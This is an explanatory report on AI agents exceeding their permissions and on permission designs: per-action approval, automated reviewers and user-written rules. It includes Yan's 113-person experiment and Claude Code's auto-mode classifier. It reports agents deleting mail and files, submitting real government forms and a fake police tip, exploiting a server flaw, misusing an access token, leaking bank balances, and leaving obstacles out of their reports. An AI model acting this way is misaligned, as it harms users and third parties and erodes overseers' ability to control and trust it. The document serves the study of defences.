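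Yue's agent only needed to read her mail to suggest what to delete. If its token had been read-only, Google would have rejected every attempt to trash a message, and the worst outcome would have been a bad list of suggestions. But once Yue liked the suggestions, she would have had to grant a second permission or delete the messages herself.

In a handful of cases in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped a user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents and settings, even though it had not lost any instructions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* relays OpenAI's explanation that the model tried to change the variable that holds this folder's location, in order to use a temporary folder, and deleted the real one by accident. It could do so only because the users had switched on "Full Access Mode" and were running it without a sandbox,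 a closed-off area that a program's actions cannot leave. OpenAI called it an honest mistake. Telling the model to be careful would not have helped much, since it apparently treated the deletion as cleaning up after itself, but a sandbox would have protected the files.

### Limiting, undoing and stopping deletions

The most direct safeguard for Yue would have been a check before each deletion, in which the harness pauses and shows the user the message's sender and subject. But OpenClaw was running typed commands, and one command can trash a single email or, with a loop, thousands. A harness that requests approval once per command would have shown Yue a line of code and treated her "yes" as permission for every deletion it made. The check works better inside the mail tool, which handles each message separately.

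If the assistant asked before deleting each of 200 emails, most people would start approving without reading after the first few dozen. A compromise is to cap the number of deletions per approval. For example, the mail tool could allow 20 deletions, then block any more until the user approves again.

| Deletions per approval | Approvals needed to clear 200 emails | Most emails lost through one careless approval |
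|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 |

Yue had approved nothing, so under a strict cap the agent would have stopped before deleting the first email. A more lenient product might count the start of the task as the first approval. She would then have lost 20 emails, and the other 180 or more would have stayed in her inbox while the agent waited for her answer. The agent had no cap, so it continued until Yue managed to stop it. With a cap, her being away from her computer would have delayed the task instead of letting the deletions continue.

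The numbers hold only if the tool applies the cap properly. It has to count emails rather than commands, since one command can cover any number of emails. It has to store the count outside the model's record, or compaction could erase the count too. Each approval should apply to a specific list of messages. Otherwise, if Yue approved "20 more" after seeing 20 newsletters, the agent could use the approval on 20 emails from her bank. Even then, a cap doesn't distinguish important emails from unimportant ones, and someone with 10,000 old messages would have to give 500 approvals. A product could allow larger batches for mailing lists than for messages from people the user has written to.

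A trash folder lets users recover deleted mail for a limited time. The comments in Yue's screenshot refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so the damage may have been less final than the headlines suggested. One of Google's standard Gmail permissions lets an outside program read, send and trash mail but not delete it permanently. The developers who lost their home directories to GPT-5.6 had no such protection unless they kept backups. A trash folder also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it can't undo other actions, such as sending an email.

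The stop control deserves the most attention from product makers, because Yue noticed the problem early and still couldn't end it from her phone. Her only control there was to send the agent a message, which the harness had to deliver and the model had to follow. A proper stop button signals the harness or the operating system to end the agent's processes, including any command still running. Yue ended them by hand at the Mac mini. She could also have revoked the agent's access token from her phone, and Google would then have refused further requests even if OpenClaw had kept sending them.

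Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for such an "emergency brake" in October 2026. He wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. Stopping also has risks. An agent that has cancelled one booking but not yet made the next leaves the user with neither, though that is usually easier to repair than another three minutes of deletions.

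### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to make the model more careful. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company's models should behave, told models to consider side effects that the user would not approve of. If a model is unsure whether a side effect is acceptable, it should pause and ask, unless it judges that the interruption would be worse for the user than the side effect. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, called for special caution before potentially destructive actions, since a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. It also acknowledges that waiting for people can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to keep its choices reversible and continue working where it can.

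Both texts rely on judgement instead of a fixed rule, which is sensible for most work, because an agent that asked before overwriting each of its own temporary files would be useless. Developers train models on such principles, so a habit of asking before mass deletion can survive even if compaction removes an instruction from the chat. OpenClaw can run on models from several makers, so whether either text applied to Yue's agent depends on the model she had chosen.

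But training does not make the habit reliable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety document published with the model) says that the model may look for alternatives and take destructive actions instead of asking the user. OpenAI adds that the problem gets worse when a product's instructions tell the model to be especially persistent. Product makers have a reason to include such instructions, since customers complain about agents that give up.

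### Test agents on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, mostly while Anthropic was testing them. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish the task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

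In one test, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model found and submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, was instructed to stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it wrongly predicted that a confirmation page would come first. A harness that blocked the submission would have prevented both errors.

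Anthropic did not say which agency received the practice-form submission. Separately, PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that a US State Department official confirmed that an Anthropic test model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and another in May 2026. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a spokesman said the department did not process any of the 20 because they were incomplete.

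The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July 2026, when Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Haiku submitted a tip saying that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable.

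*Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (Geo News, 2026) points out that Haiku's instructions banned creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. The people who wrote the test had overlooked that action. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. That is plausible, and it makes the case more relevant to ordinary users, because an assistant that treats a live website as an exercise can do something serious without bad intent.

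Other cases come closer to deliberate evasion. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and it used that access to finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to obtain data that visitors normally pay for. Anthropic considered all of these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier in the year. In its September analysis of the break-ins, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

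Anthropic responded mainly with limits outside the model. It cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations and moved some tests to offline copies of websites. It also built tools to detect and block such behaviour, and restricted what the model can do with its web-fetching tool, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A company can take its tests offline, but not a personal assistant whose job is to submit forms on live websites.

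### How often agents overstep

These disclosures show what can happen but not how often, because Anthropic found the cases by searching its transcripts for trouble. The largest figure in circulation doesn't give a rate either, because nobody has published the number of runs behind it. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. As Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relays, the total includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm.

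METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made a more careful collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. By May 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Both scores depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model did the finer grading.

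Twenty-five of the 44 cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The sample is lopsided, because 21 of the public cases come from Anthropic's system cards, which may mean that Anthropic reports more than others, and METR chose the most interesting of its own cases from over 100 instances of cheating. The word "knowingly" also excludes many of the accidents an ordinary user would worry about. If compaction had removed Yue's instruction, her agent's first deletions might not qualify, although continuing after being told to stop might.

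To measure how often a model oversteps, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the same security test many times on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The test took place in a simulated environment, and AISI watched whether the model attacked software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, and the model may have noticed that the environment was simulated. The task was also very different from tidying an inbox, so the 29.2% figure is not a good estimate of how often a personal assistant would overstep.

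One detail carries over to consumer products. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Training a model to ask therefore protects users only if the harness handles the answer properly. The harness should accept approval only from the user, through a channel the model can't confuse with any other. Whether the user then decides well is a separate problem.

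Evidence from settings closer to office work is mostly not quantified. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. OpenAI tests its models on fixed sets of realistic tasks for destructive actions, exposure of sensitive data and exceeded permissions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the result for OpenAI's November 2026 models, which performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions are more worrying than the other result for users who rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

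Test scores may not match behaviour in ordinary use either. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if the models were behaving well just to pass. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in practice, so the scores are useful for comparing models, but they can't be used to predict how often a model will go too far in ordinary use.

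The closest thing to such a figure comes from Li and colleagues, who replayed developers' work sessions for ConLeash and found an average of nearly six calls per session that went beyond what the developer had approved. Most of those calls were probably harmless, but they suggest that agents routinely exceed their approval during ordinary work.

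## An experiment with 113 people: who should approve each action

Summer Yue's agent deleted her email because nothing outside the model checked its commands first. A harness can add such a check by asking the user to approve each action, having a second model decide, or applying rules the user wrote earlier. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested all three designs on people who don't work in software. The user-written rules stopped the fewest unwanted actions, though one might expect them to give the firmest control.

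### Three ways to decide

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip and proposes to add $12 of travel insurance, which the user hasn't asked for.

With per-action approval, the harness shows the user each proposed action and waits for "Allow" or "Deny". The user sees every action, but also has to respond to harmless ones, such as looking up the travel time to the airport.

With automated review, a second model compares the proposed action with the user's request and decides whether it may run. If the second model flags the action, some products ask the user, while others block the action and let the agent try a different approach. The user gets fewer prompts but has to rely on decisions that are hard to inspect.

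With rules written in advance, the user decides once for a whole class of actions. Yan defined the classes by their consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each class, the user chooses "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Choosing "Never" for spending would block the insurance without a prompt. With "Ask me first", the user still has to approve each action in that class.

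### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan recruited US residents through the testing platform UserTesting on 4 and 5 August 2026 and paid them $10 each. Yan then excluded some participants using criteria set in advance, which left 113 people: 34 with per-action approval, 44 with automated review and 35 with written rules.

Everyone supervised the same scripted assistant through one pretend day, in a session that took about 11 minutes. The assistant handled email and calendar entries in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon and finished the trip plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. In some, the assistant did something unnecessary, such as buying a lounge pass, and in others it read something unnecessary, such as the user's bank transactions. Participants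 saw a plain-language description of every action, including any amount or recipient.

Before the study, Yan had a Claude model judge each action once, and everyone in the automated reviewer group got the same result. The model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The other three were the airport ride, throwing away a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. In the group with written rules, five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the four classes and ran without a prompt.

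| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Overreach actions that ran, per person | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the necessary actions, so per-action approval and automated review did not provide better protection by refusing everything.

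The rules cut the number of prompts by about two fifths, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time. Participants took about 31 seconds to write their four rules, which offset most of the time they saved later. On a second day, they might have saved about 44 of the 142 seconds by reusing the same rules.

Afterwards, all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between them. People with the weakest protection apparently didn't notice that it was weaker, so customer satisfaction would be a poor guide for a company choosing between these designs.

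### Why the written rules protected least

The 35 participants wrote 140 rules. They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of them, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen participants chose "Ask me first" for all four classes.

The group faced 245 overreach actions, seven for each person. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 through. Participants decided the remaining 199 themselves, approving 133 and denying 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran.

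This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the group did worse than people who had no rules at all. The participants with written rules also said yes more often when the same action came up:

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Written rules, where the rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
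| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column somewhat overstates approval in the other two groups, because the most cautious people had chosen "Never" and so didn't see the prompt. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who didn't see a prompt would have refused it, the group would still have approved 133 of 245 actions (54.3%), compared with 40.3% under per-action approval.

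Yan's data cannot explain the rest. Perhaps people who had just set up rules felt that those rules covered the dangerous cases. They may also have seen a prompt as a sign that the assistant was obeying them, and answered it more generously. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so these are guesses.

The popularity of "Ask me first" is easier to explain. Before the task, each participant had judged two examples from each class, such as paying a small fee needed for a booking and buying an optional extra. The two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs, and in 53 of those 66 the participant then chose "Ask me first" as the rule. This was sensible, because "Never" for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and "Do it automatically" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. A rule that covered only optional purchases might have served them better.

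The choices about private information are harder to explain this way. Both actions in that class were overreach, so "Never" would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. They didn't know which actions would come up that day, and a real assistant often needs private information to be useful.

People's earlier opinions also didn't reliably predict their decisions once the assistant made a specific proposal. In 56 cases where the rule was "ask", the participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do that sort of thing, but they approved 24 of them. People are more likely to think about privacy when asked a general question about reading private messages than when a prompt interrupts a trip they want to get on with.

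### Limits of the experiment

Participants in Yan's study could not lose money, files or privacy, so people may be more careful with their own bank accounts. They may also be less careful when they are busy with other things, since the participants had nothing to do but answer prompts. The study took a single session, so it could not measure how people change their rules after a bad experience.

Yan was the sole author and had no institutional funding or access to an ethics board, so the study had no formal ethics review, though participants gave informed consent. Not all participants were randomly assigned, because Yan later added people to the written-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. The original random assignment covered 94 people, only 16 of them in the written-rules group. Among those 94, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, so the additions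 didn't create the result.

The figure for automated review is weak evidence of how good such reviewers are. Yan's reviewer flagged every overreach action but blocked none, so the people in that group still decided whether each one went ahead. A reviewer that missed some overreach would have done worse, and one that blocked actions itself could have done much better.

The results also depend on how overreach is defined. Yan counted any action the task didn't call for, even if the user might welcome it. Most people were happy for the assistant to ring the airport, and choosing to buy $12 of travel insurance when offered it is hardly a security failure. Leaving out the airport call raises the blocked share to about 68% with per-action approval, 60% with automated review and 45% with written rules. The three methods rank in the same order, but some of the remaining approvals were surely reasonable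 too.

Written rules would also work less reliably in a real product, because a program has to work out which class each tool belongs to. Yan built a program that uses a model to classify tools from their names and descriptions, and compared its labels with those of three people. When Yan simulated a "Never" rule for each type of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

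### Consent fatigue among Claude Code's users

People who answer many permission requests tend to stop thinking about them, which is called consent fatigue. Eighteen prompts are hardly enough to cause it. Programmers who use Claude Code may see hundreds in a day, and Anthropic has published figures on how they respond.

Users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Sixty-two percent of users had also at some point avoided prompts by switching off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that can do almost anything on a computer.

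A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 are harmless. The share of dangerous requests that people stop is a better measure of attention, and Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. While they worked on coding tasks in a test environment, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

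Yan's participants stopped 59.6% of overreach under per-action approval, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Differences between the tasks probably explain the gap. Yan's participants had no other work and got a plain-language description of every action, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and saw one dangerous shell command among many harmless ones. Most office work with an agent probably falls between the two.

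Anthropic sells auto mode and has reason to present it favorably. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and even careful people might relax in a study environment. Anthropic also compared real sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions, a model graded them, and users had chosen their own mode. The drop from 17% to 5% is more convincing evidence of fatigue, since it doesn't depend on how good auto mode is.

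### How auto mode decides

Auto mode came out in March 2026 as an alternative to switching off permission prompts. The engineers said the original version sorted actions in three steps.

1. Reading files, searching and other actions that change nothing run at once. So do actions covered by the user's narrower "always allow" rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
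2. Changes to files inside the current project also run without review, because programmers can normally undo them with their version history.
3. Everything else goes to a model called a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block, it considers the action again at greater length.

The second look makes auto mode much less annoying but less safe. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted. With the second look, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. That 17% is about nine misses in only 52 cases.

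The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps out text planted by an attacker. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent deletes a job whose name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

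When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands decisions back to the user.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved consent. The classifier correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Robb and Meta likewise disagreed about what consent covered, and having a model review actions doesn't remove that problem. The replayed sessions in the ConLeash study showed that auto mode also lets through actions that look safe but exceed what the user approved.

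Anthropic called the system a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. It later strengthened the classifier with help from the safety company Apollo Research, and the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got past it fell from 12% to 7%. The August 2026 post still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

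### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Researchers have proposed many other designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 that let individual users set permissions, and identifies three recurring aims. Twelve try to spare users effort, for example by letting them write permissions in ordinary language. Eleven turn permissions into precise rules with a fixed meaning. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary program code checks the actions. None of the 21 fully achieves all three aims.

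The aims conflict. Ordinary language is easy for the user, but a model usually has to translate it into a rule and can misunderstand it. Asking the user about each action avoids the translation but gives the user more work. ConLeash, which Michael and Roesner did not include, also depends on a model's translation.

One of the two closest attempts is *AC4A* (2026), by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman. A user can ask in ordinary language for an agent to look at their July appointments. AC4A turns the request into a formal permission, which the user can inspect and change before it takes effect. If the agent later requests something outside the permission, AC4A shows which part is missing. It works less well when permissions overlap, because removing one may leave another that covers the same data. Michael and Roesner also object that its rules lack a full formal definition, and that outside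 tool makers supply the checks and may use AI in them. The other attempt, PRUDENTIA, prompts the user too often.

Another approach is to predict the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied what influences people's decisions and trained a model to predict them. This could spare users many prompts, but Yan's participants often approved what they had earlier said they would never allow. A system trained on their first answers would have blocked things they later accepted, while training it on their clicks would have included their careless approvals.

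Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up new accounts, gave each agent access to a Gmail account or a folder if it had a setting for that, and assigned it tasks under every available permission. Then they revoked the access and checked whether the revocation worked.

- Claude, the chatbot, offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it repeatedly created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the request had gone out marked as needing no approval. A draft does little harm, especially when the user has asked for one, but the label promised a prompt, and users could not turn the exception off without blocking the tool. The researchers reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.
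- Claude Cowork asked before it read or deleted files in a folder. New sessions started without earlier permissions, but an old session kept them when the user reopened it. The researchers found no way to withdraw them within the app.
- ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed a permission. Users could not approve anything in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.
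- Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, asked by default. It also had an automated reviewer that users could switch on, though only for all tools in a session together.

Users of these products mostly had to choose between answering constant prompts and relying on a process they could barely see or adjust. One advantage of the commercial agents was that they usually let people change a permission later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. Michael and Roesner could observe the products only from outside, though they repeated the Claude test several times before reporting it.

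Some of these findings are now out of date. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and on 22 October it announced that most of its Claude apps would follow a week later. Michael and Roesner describe the unannounced reviewer they found in the chatbot as distinct from Claude Code's auto mode, so it's unclear from the announcement whether "Needs approval" now always brings a prompt. OpenAI released a new version of Codex's reviewer in the summer, and its newer dots have Custom Rules. Hall, writing for the technology site 9to5Mac, noted that OpenAI had at one point withheld automated approval from its most powerful version of GPT-5.6 as a precaution.

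### Which decisions to leave to the user

Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and the agent often can't tell. The researchers built six permission assistants to compare ways of involving people, and tested them in three scenarios with three programs that played the user. User input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the user's effort, but no assistant did best in every case.

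Simulated users let researchers repeat a test exactly, but they show fatigue only in the ways that someone has programmed. Brigham and colleagues included permission fatigue in their simulation and concluded that designers have to allow for it. One of their assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case could fail in a later one.

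The main argument for fewer prompts is that they preserve users' attention. If a user stops 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and 5% later, every harmless prompt makes the next dangerous one a little more likely to get through. But showing fewer prompts isn't enough to make people careful. In Yan's automated-review group, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and people still approved 46.1% of them. Those participants probably weren't tired, but the proposals looked helpful and gave them no obvious reason to refuse.

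The content of the question may therefore matter as much as the number of questions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. Many of those refusals surely concern quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A plan also lets the user see the whole task at once, such as "I'll find the booking, move the table to 8:30 and change your calendar". After the user agrees, a reviewer could compare each action with the plan and say clearly when one goes beyond it. Yan's prompts described the action without mentioning that the user hadn't asked for it. A warning might have changed some answers, but nobody has tested this on the same 18 actions.

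Software practitioners want something similar. Based on interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the two separate when the agent changes its plan. Practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would suit a calendar change but not a message containing a home address.

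For long runs of technical commands, automated review is probably the better choice for most people, because they are unlikely to judge a shell command better than Anthropic's testers did. But everyone who uses the same automated reviewer is exposed to the same blind spots, so an attacker who finds one can use it on all of them, whereas careless people make different mistakes at different times.

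A "Never" rule doesn't require the user's attention when the assistant acts, but it has to fit the task. In Yan's study, ten "Never" rules for private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no necessary ones. The six "Never" rules for spending, sending and deleting blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones. People can therefore safely forbid whole classes of action that a job doesn't involve, such as reading bank records while arranging a dinner. Where an assistant needs some freedom to spend or send messages, they need narrower limits on the amount or the recipient.

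## Bank balances posted to a work chat: what an agent may read and pass on

Read-only access to a bank account prevents an agent from moving money, but it can still expose the account's balances. Shane Mac gave one of his agents this access, and in autumn 2026 a picture of his balances reached his colleagues.

### Two agents and a Slack channel

Mac, chief executive and co-founder of the startup XMTP Labs, had used Grok Bot since August without trouble, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. An agent he had named "Personal CFO" could read his bank accounts, and he had linked another, "Chief of Staff", to his company's Slack. Then an employee alerted him to a Slack message with a screenshot of his checking and savings balances, the construction costs of a house project, and regular charges for Netflix and car insurance.

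Mac wanted a monthly summary sent only to him, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*. The summary instead appeared under his name in a channel for executives, who could read it for about two hours.

The published explanations differ. Heute, relaying the German magazine t3n, reports that the finance agent had no access to Slack but could exchange messages with the agent that did. According to that report, one agent had the title "CFO", so the other considered the executive channel a sensible place to post. Mac wrote on X that nobody had prompted this. The Wall Street Journal reports that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. In a follow-up post, Mac wrote that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Both explanations can be true if Mac had asked for the report in vague terms and never mentioned Slack. If the explanation about the title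 came from the agents, it deserves the same caution as Muse's report to Robb.

The Grok Bot team told Mac that it had fixed the problem. He switched off all his personal connectors for the time being.

### Why "read-only" did not contain the information

The bank connection may well have worked as advertised. Grok Bot's finance integration, which SpaceXAI announced on 26 September, connects through Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts. PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) reports that the connection is read-only, which means it cannot transfer money, and that Grok never receives the user's bank login.

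But "read-only" limits only what an agent can do to the account. Once the harness has added the balances to the model's record, any tool that accepts text or pictures can pass them on. According to t3n, neither of Mac's agents had dangerous permissions on its own. Personal CFO could read the bank data and write to Chief of Staff, which could read that message and post in Slack, so together they could publish his bank balance. Someone who checked each agent's permissions separately would have missed this.

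The number of such routes grows much faster than the number of permissions. If an agent can read from and write to *n* apps, the user has approved *n* connections but opened *n* × (*n* − 1) routes from one app to another. Five apps give 20 routes. Jesse Levey, the founder of a Bay Area startup, told the Wall Street Journal that an agent would need access to "maybe like 65 different apps" to manage his three children's activities. Sixty-five apps would give 4,160 routes. Most would be harmless, but nobody could review them all, and a user who is asked for permission once per app is never told about them.

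Mac could have prevented this leak by keeping the two agents from talking to each other, but Chief of Staff could then no longer ask about his travel budget, for example. Fixing the recipient would have been less restrictive. The monthly report always goes to the same person, so ordinary program code could send it to Mac's own address whatever the model writes. For less regular messages, the harness could mark bank data as sensitive and ask for approval before sending anything that contains it to another person. ConLeash keeps such a mark on data within one agent's work, but here the mark would also have had to stay on the data when it passed to a second agent. Searching outgoing text for amounts would not have caught balances in a screenshot.

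### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, set out in her 2004 article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* and later in the book *Privacy in Context*, explains what was wrong with the Slack post. People share information in a particular setting, such as a doctor's surgery or a bank, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. In Nissenbaum's view, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Secrecy alone doesn't determine whether a flow is acceptable. A doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

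A description of an information flow must specify five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it moves. Nissenbaum calls these terms the transmission principle, and examples include "in confidence", "with consent" and "because the law requires it".

| Feature | The report Mac wanted | The post in Slack |
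|---|---|---|
| Sender | His finance agent | An agent writing in Mac's name |
| Recipient | Mac | Executives at his company |
| Subject | Mac | Mac |
| Type of information | Balances, building costs, regular bills | The same |
| Terms | In confidence, for his own budgeting | None he had set, and readers could copy it |

The subject and type of information were the same in both messages, so a filter that looked only for bank data would have blocked the report Mac wanted as well as the unwanted post. The change in the recipient and the terms of sharing caused the harm. The change of sender made it slightly worse, because colleagues could think Mac had shared the figures himself.

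The same analysis can permit a flow that looks alarming. Shalini Dinesh, a Muse user in Austin, had the agent organise her son's 13th birthday party, and it looked for restaurants that could deliver food suited to the guests' allergies. These allergies are medical information about other people's children, which parents give a host so that their children get safe food. Passing the information to the kitchen serves that purpose, but passing it to the shop that supplies the party bags would not.

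The theory identifies which facts matter but doesn't supply the norms, which people disagree about. Colleagues at one company discuss their salaries openly, while those at another would be horrified to. Understanding the norms also doesn't help an agent that has its facts wrong. If Mac's agent really confused two chat groups, it might have answered correctly when asked whether executives should see his bank balance, and still have posted it to them.

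### Tests of whether agents respect the norms

Yijia Shao, Tianshi Li and colleagues tested this difference between knowing a norm and following it in *PrivacyLens* (2024). They started from short descriptions of improper information flows, each specifying Nissenbaum's five features, and expanded each into a story and then into a simulated record of an agent at work. In the record, the agent had already read emails, notes or calendar entries containing something sensitive. The model had to take the last step, such as writing the message the user had asked for, and could do so without revealing the sensitive detail because the request never called for it.

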